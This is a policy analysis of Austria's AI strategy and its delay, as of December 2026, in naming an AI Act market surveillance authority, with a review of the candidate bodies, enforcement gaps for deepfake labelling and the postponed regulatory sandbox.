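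Pröll proposed a "calculator principle" for schools, under which children should first learn basic skills and only then use AI as a tool. He wants primary schools to be screen-free, according to News.at's *Pröll will Umgang mit KI in die Verfassung schreiben* (2026). His tone is more cautious than that of the 2024 plan with its AI learning software, although the 100 pilot schools were not necessarily primary schools.

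The proposal that made the headlines was to add a new aim to the constitution: "Technological progress must serve people." Austria already has such constitutional aims for environmental protection and animal welfare. They commit the state to a direction, but people usually cannot base a lawsuit on them. In APA-OTS's *Kugler* (2026), Gudrun Kugler, the ÖVP's spokeswoman on human rights, welcomed the idea and argued that dignity, privacy, free speech, equal treatment and the protection of children must apply fully in the age of AI.

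In the blog post *KI-Strategie Österreich*, Januschewsky (2026), a consultant who advises small businesses on the AI Act, objected that the aim sounds grand, costs nothing and binds nobody. The last claim is slightly overstated, because in 2017 a Vienna court relied partly on the aim of environmental protection when it refused permission for a third runway at the city's airport. But the Constitutional Court overturned the refusal within months, so such an aim is weak protection at best. The new aim would also be hard to pass, because a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the National Council and the coalition parties won 110 of its 183 seats in 2024. They would need the Greens or the FPÖ, and both have attacked Pröll's plans.

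Anyone can rate, comment on and add to the proposals at kipppunkt.gv.at. From spring 2027, officials are to evaluate the responses and settle the technical, legal and financial questions, and the strategy should follow by the end of June. That gives officials about four months at most to work out what 15 fields of action would cost and who would be responsible for each.

The Chancellery says it agreed the 15 fields with experts. The introduction to the agenda does not name the experts or mention the AI Advisory Board, although advising on the national strategy is one of the board's statutory tasks.

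### The dispute over money

On the day of the chancellor's order, the Greens complained about the missing budget. In APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), their digitalisation spokesman Süleyman Zorba said that the government had again made an AI announcement without anything that would turn it into policy. He demanded a binding timetable, clear responsibilities and a say for parliament before the government presented results. He also wanted power grids, banks, hospitals and public authorities to practise for attacks by autonomous AI agents, as they do for blackouts.

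Part of this complaint also applies to Zorba's own party, which was in government when AIM AT 2030 came out without a budget. Pröll met one of the demands in November by giving a date for the strategy, but Januschewsky found no budget figure, measurable targets or division of responsibilities between ministries in the agenda.

The government has postponed the financial questions until spring 2027. It says it will settle the funding of the UN centre with the Foreign Ministry and international partners. The computing community is to use existing EU structures and funds.

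This is a fair answer for a consultation paper, since it would have been odd to ask the public which proposals it wanted if the government had already fixed the sums. It is a poor excuse for the years before. The Court of Audit criticised the missing budget in June 2025, but the government did not begin a new strategy for another 15 months. If the 2027 strategy also lacks a budget, the government will have repeated a mistake that the court had pointed out.

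The FPÖ's leader, Herbert Kickl, accused Pröll of having used AI for the agenda, and Heute's *Kickl wirft ihm KI-Einsatz vor* (2026) reported that Pröll's office hit back. Januschewsky, himself a critic of the paper, pointed out that the accusation that AI had written most of it rested on an AI detector, which he considered unreliable. The Federation of Austrian Industries and the Association of Municipalities praised the speech, according to Leadersnet's *Prölls KI-Rede enthielt weitreichende Pläne für den Wirtschaftsstandort* (2026). Both represent groups that would benefit from the plans, manufacturers through the mission for physical AI and municipalities through local data centres.

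The Greens also objected that Austria still had no supervisory authority under the AI Act. When Stocker proposed the UN centre in October, Zorba replied in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026) that Vienna was a good place for it, but that the government should first do its duty at home.

### The seven points in December 2026

By December 2026 the government had at least partly acted on several of the board's requests, though not necessarily because of the board's advice. The Court of Audit had also criticised the old strategy, AI had changed enormously since 2021, and a new government would probably have wanted its own strategy.

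| Request of October 2024 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite AIM AT 2030 completely, then agree a concrete plan with all ministries | Begun: the chancellor ordered a new strategy in September 2026, and the consultation is open. The strategy should be ready by mid-2027 |
| Create a state secretariat for digitalisation with enough capacity | Largely done: Pröll is in charge of digitalisation at the Chancellery. It is unclear whether he has enough staff to coordinate all ministries |
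| Found an independent national competence centre with computing power | Partly done: Austria has won an AI Factory and has an action plan on AI skills. An independent centre is not one of the agenda's 15 fields |
| Use differential privacy and similar methods in the data strategy | Open: data is one of the 15 fields, but the government has yet to settle the details |
| Take part in all European AI initiatives | Partly done: Austria takes part in the AI Factories and has proposed a European computing community, for which it still needs partners |
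| Attract the research centres of global AI companies | Open: the agenda puts more weight on Austrian industry and on helping AI companies to grow |
| Protect public trust, media diversity and media literacy | Begun: democracy and the media are among the 15 fields, and Austria and Germany have started their TikTok initiative |

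## The missing supervisory authority, from August 2025 to December 2026

The Greens' objection was correct. By early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, Austria had not named a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority, and had not set penalties for breaches of the AI Act. The implementing law (Durchführungsgesetz) meant to settle all three points was still an unpublished draft.

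### From the first promise to the latest

According to Januschewsky, State Secretary Pröll admitted to the newspaper *Salzburger Nachrichten* in the summer of 2025 that Austria was late. He said a solution would come by the end of that summer and the authority would start in the autumn, but it did not start then.

In April 2026 Süleyman Zorba and other Green members of parliament sent Chancellor Stocker 15 questions about the delay. Stocker (2026) answered on 2 June that the government was still coordinating the draft law, which officials had prepared with the ministries concerned and with bodies that might become the authorities. He did not explain why Austria had missed the deadline. He gave no date and no figures for staff or money, because talks on the law and the budget were continuing. The Greens had also asked whether Austria had sent the Commission the report on its authorities' resources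 that Article 70 requires, but he did not say.

Zorba's group had put the same questions to Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler of the SPÖ, whose ministry is responsible for the media. Babler (2026) replied in a single sentence that his ministry had no responsibility for implementing the AI Act. Little can be learned from this about what the SPÖ, the second-largest coalition party, wants, although the Act's rules on deepfakes and AI-written articles directly affect the media.

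The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. The day before, Pröll presented a uniform label for AI in the federal administration (Bundeskanzleramt, *Pröll*, 2026). A new chatbot called "ida" was the first to carry it. The government had therefore prepared its own offices to comply, but no Austrian authority could check whether others complied.

Pröll gave a new date in a radio interview on 21 November, two days after his Kipppunkt speech. He said he was confident of having a complaints office by the end of the year, where people could, for example, report missing AI labels. News.at's *Pröll* (2026) quotes him as saying that negotiations with the coalition partners were in their final stages. This appears to be the government's latest public statement on the timetable.

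The coalition could reach an agreement or produce a bill by the end of December, but an office that investigates complaints is much less likely by then. The law that created the AI Service Desk took about two months to get from its introduction in parliament to the Federal Law Gazette, and it set up only an advice office. A complaints office would also meet only part of the obligation, because a market surveillance authority has other tasks besides receiving complaints.

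### Which rules nobody enforces

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI but not the bans or the start of the transparency duties.

| Rules | Apply from | Situation in Austria in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No market surveillance authority and no national penalties |
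| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, with a few more months for machine-readable marks from older generators | No market surveillance authority and no national penalties |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | Nothing to enforce yet |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2028, originally August 2027 | Nothing to enforce yet |

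The National Law Review, a legal news service, gives the new date for high-risk uses, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an overview by the law firm Orrick, gives the year for products.

Most of the duties an authority would check for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027, so Austria's gap is smaller than some critics suggest. The delay weakens Zorba's complaint, made in October on the press release service APA-OTS, that nobody was checking these systems. His other two complaints, that nobody stops banned practices and that citizens do not know where to complain, are sound.

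The gap will probably affect penalties even after it ends. Austrian administrative law forbids punishing an act that carried no penalty at the time. If a company publishes an unlabelled deepfake before the implementing law sets the penalties, a future authority could order the company to add a label but probably could not fine it for the earlier breach.

The amendment also gives that authority more to do. The recitals of the Europäische Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain a new ban on AI systems for making intimate images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. In Obrecht's example of the schoolgirl, an authority could now act against the app's provider, while the criminal and civil courts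 would still deal with the schoolmates who made the images.

According to the same recitals, the AI Act was changed partly because missing technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision had made compliance more costly than expected. epicenter.works, a digital rights organisation in Vienna, had warned of a link between late authorities and changes to the law soon after the August 2025 deadline. In a joint letter, it and 30 other organisations complained that almost no member state had met its obligations while governments were already discussing whether to "stop the clock". They wanted the Commission to make the states act, and they argued that each delay weakened people's rights and the credibility of the law.

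### What existing supervisors can do

Stocker mainly argued in his defence that other forms of supervision continue. The Greens had asked who was checking AI in credit assessments and personnel management. He replied that the AI Act is a product safety law, which adds to existing rules and supervisory structures but does not replace them. The financial supervisor still supervises banks, for instance.

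This is a good answer for the Green MPs' own two examples. Both are high-risk uses, so the AI Act's specific duties do not apply to them yet, and data protection law already gives people some protection. In its spring newsletter (1/2026), the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026) points to the right not to be subject to an important decision that a machine makes alone, such as one on a loan. It also reports a growing number of complaints about AI systems. An applicant whom an algorithm rejects without human involvement can therefore already complain to the authority.

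But the answer does not cover the rules that do apply. A company can hide that its chatbot is a machine, or publish an unlabelled deepfake, without breaking any data protection or banking rule, and no existing supervisor enforces Article 50 as part of its other work.

Stocker also pointed to the bodies that Austria has been naming under Article 77 since November 2024, including the Datenschutzbehörde. When these bodies suspect that a high-risk system violates fundamental rights, they can obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires for it. If the documents do not settle the matter, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. They then use what they have learned in proceedings under their own laws.

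The Article 77 power cannot fill the gap. It concerns high-risk systems, and most deepfakes and chatbots are not high-risk. Much of the documentation will not have to exist before December 2027. The second step also needs the authority that Austria lacks. And Article 77 does not allow a body to take a product off the market or fine a company for breaking the AI Act.

Government offices are also introducing AI themselves. The Greens asked about GovGPT, a chatbot for the administration, and about AI in the electronic files that officials work with. Stocker replied that the responsible offices classify the risks of their projects, test them in several phases and provide for human oversight. The offices are therefore assessing their own projects, a practice in which the Court of Audit had found weaknesses in 2024. Stocker was right that the AI Act does not require general supervision of all AI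 in the administration, but the Act does treat some uses in typical government work, such as policing and asylum, as high-risk.

### The complaint that nobody could take

In early October 2026, the Austrian human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch wanted to complain about deepfakes that it believed violated the AI Act. The AI Service Desk told it that Austria was behind with the legislation and had no complaints body. SOS Mitmensch (2026) published its account on 19 November, the day of Pröll's speech.

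The organisation had also asked Pröll's office about the law. The office replied that a draft was "in political coordination" and declined to give a date because talks were continuing. Stocker had told parliament much the same in June, five and a half months earlier.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who believes that someone has broken the rules complain to a market surveillance authority. If Austria had had one, it could have received the complaint about the deepfakes. It would first have had to establish who published them, since the duty to disclose applies only to those who use AI professionally. That would normally include a company or a political party, but not a private person who posts a fake for fun. If the duty applied, the authority could have demanded a label and, under an implementing law, imposed a fine.

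SOS Mitmensch overlooked that limit when it wrote that the law had banned spreading deepfakes without sufficient labelling since August. Its statement does not identify the deepfakes or their publishers, so it is unclear whether the complaint would have succeeded. It also gives no figures for its claim that the number of such fakes is exploding. The incident is still good evidence of the gap, because nobody could examine the complaint.

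SOS Mitmensch said that the rules "cannot be enforced" and that this encourages manipulation and hate. The first claim is true of the AI Act, but other laws still apply. Someone defamed by a deepfake can sue, and incitement to hatred is a crime even if AI made the picture. Those left without a remedy are mainly people misled by a fake that attacks no one in particular, and a labelling duty is meant to protect them.

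### The candidates

The AI Act lets each state give the tasks to one or more authorities, as long as they are independent and have enough qualified staff. Austria is debating four options.

The Greens want to build on RTR. In July 2026 Zorba argued on APA-OTS that the preparatory work had long been done, because RTR's AI Service Desk could become the authority once the government gave it powers and money. Zorba co-sponsored the law that created the desk, so he is also defending his own work. But RTR has staff who know the AI Act and already talk to the companies concerned, and Gorzala also called the desk a good starting point in 2024. Germany has chosen a similar body. According to the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, the German implementing law has cleared the upper chamber and concentrates market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator.

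RTR would also need independence from ministers, not just powers and money. Ministers can currently instruct it on the desk's work, which is hard to reconcile with Article 70. When the Greens asked how the future authorities would be independent, Stocker said that they must above all be independent of companies that make or use AI. He did not mention independence from the government, which matters just as much when ministries also use AI.

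The data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) will probably get part of the work in any case. Article 74(8) covers AI in law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections, and biometric systems in those areas. Matthias Schmidl, who heads the authority, wrote in the newsletter that the law must name it for these uses and that parliament could give it others as well. Stocker writes more exactly that it must be the data protection authority or an equivalent one. But an equivalent would need the same guarantees of independence, and creating a second such body for a few uses would make little sense.

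One argument for giving the authority a larger role is that it already has this independence and knows how to handle complaints. It has also asked one of its departments to prepare for the AI Act. Schmidl himself did not campaign for a larger role. He called market surveillance "something completely different" from protecting fundamental rights, because it means checking products and, if necessary, ordering companies to withdraw them. His authority would need technical experts, but in 2025 it had more complaints to handle and fewer staff. It also faces new duties on platform work and political advertising. He wrote that it could not take on the AI Act without additional posts.

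The third possibility is to use existing sector supervisors, and the main argument for it is that the AI Act already relies on them in some areas. The Act makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, unless the state decides otherwise. It normally leaves products such as machinery and medical devices to the authorities that already check them. These bodies know their industries, and a manufacturer would not have to deal with two inspectors for the same machine. But no sector supervisor is an obvious choice to oversee chatbots and deepfakes, so Austria would still need a general authority for the rules that already apply. Companies would also need someone to tell them which supervisor was responsible for them.

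The coalition party NEOS wants a single digital authority. The party's digitalisation spokeswoman, Ines Holzegger, told the news agency APA that the authority should combine the main powers in digital matters and serve as a one-stop shop. This would be simplest for citizens and companies, who often do not know whether their problem concerns data protection, a platform or AI. But it would probably take longest, because the government would have to reorganise existing bodies and protect the independence that EU law guarantees to the data protection authority. NEOS could avoid the delay by starting with AI and adding other powers later, but Holzegger did not describe such a plan.

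The notifying authority has attracted little public debate. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that the few draft plans available from elsewhere in the EU just before the 2025 deadline usually gave the notifying role to a central body and split market surveillance among several. Austria has a little more time to settle this role because, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, organisations that already certify products under certain other EU laws may, if they meet some conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate approval under the AI Act.

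### What is holding up the coalition

Pröll says that the complaints office is in the government's programme and would have existed long ago if it had been up to him. He blames the delay on differing views about the basic structure. He wants to avoid duplication and "hundreds of authorities" arguing about who is responsible.

None of the four proposals comes near that number. The worry behind the remark is reasonable, since AI touches almost every area that the state already supervises and companies would suffer from contradictory instructions. The omnibus also asks national authorities to avoid overlaps. But the worry is a weaker explanation for a delay of 16 months, because Article 70 lets a state change its choice later and notify the Commission. Austria could have named RTR or the data protection authority for the transparency duties and kept negotiating about the rest.

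Zorba gave a less flattering explanation in July, saying that the coalition had spent a year arguing about who would be in charge. He called this a politics of posts at the country's expense. Pröll's remarks confirm that there was a dispute, but not that it was about posts. Of the two smaller coalition parties, only NEOS has clearly said in public what it wants. It welcomed Pröll's announcement in November, which suggests that NEOS and the ÖVP no longer disagreed much.

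Money may also be an obstacle. Stocker and Schmidl both mentioned the budget negotiations, and every option requires technical staff, for whom the state has to compete with industry.

### The delayed sandbox

Austria had wanted a regulatory sandbox at the beginning of 2024. In June 2026, two months before the AI Act's original deadline for opening one, Stocker still could not say when it would open, where it would be or what it would cost. He reported only preparatory work with the bodies that might become responsible.

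The sandbox depends on the same law as the authority, because a competent authority has to supervise the tests. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what they do in the sandbox. This protection matters little in Austria while nobody can impose fines, but a company that wants to sell its system across the EU also gets advice and written proof of what it has tested. Small firms without a legal department would benefit most.

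Under the omnibus, the EU's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority access for small and medium-sized companies. Austrian firms could use it if their systems fall within the AI Office's remit. For other systems, Austria could share a sandbox with another member state. This would save Austria some of the cost but still require an Austrian authority to take part.

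### Pressure from Brussels

The European Commission says it may open infringement proceedings against states that failed to name a market surveillance authority on time. There is no public sign that it has done so against Austria.

Many other member states were also late. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the AI Act had only eight entries for 27 member states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). A state may have chosen its authorities without yet appearing on the list, but the low number helps to explain why the Commission might hesitate to single out one country. Infringement proceedings would also be slow. They begin with a formal letter, to which a government usually has two months to reply, so even a case opened in December 2026 would be unlikely to force a decision before spring 2027.
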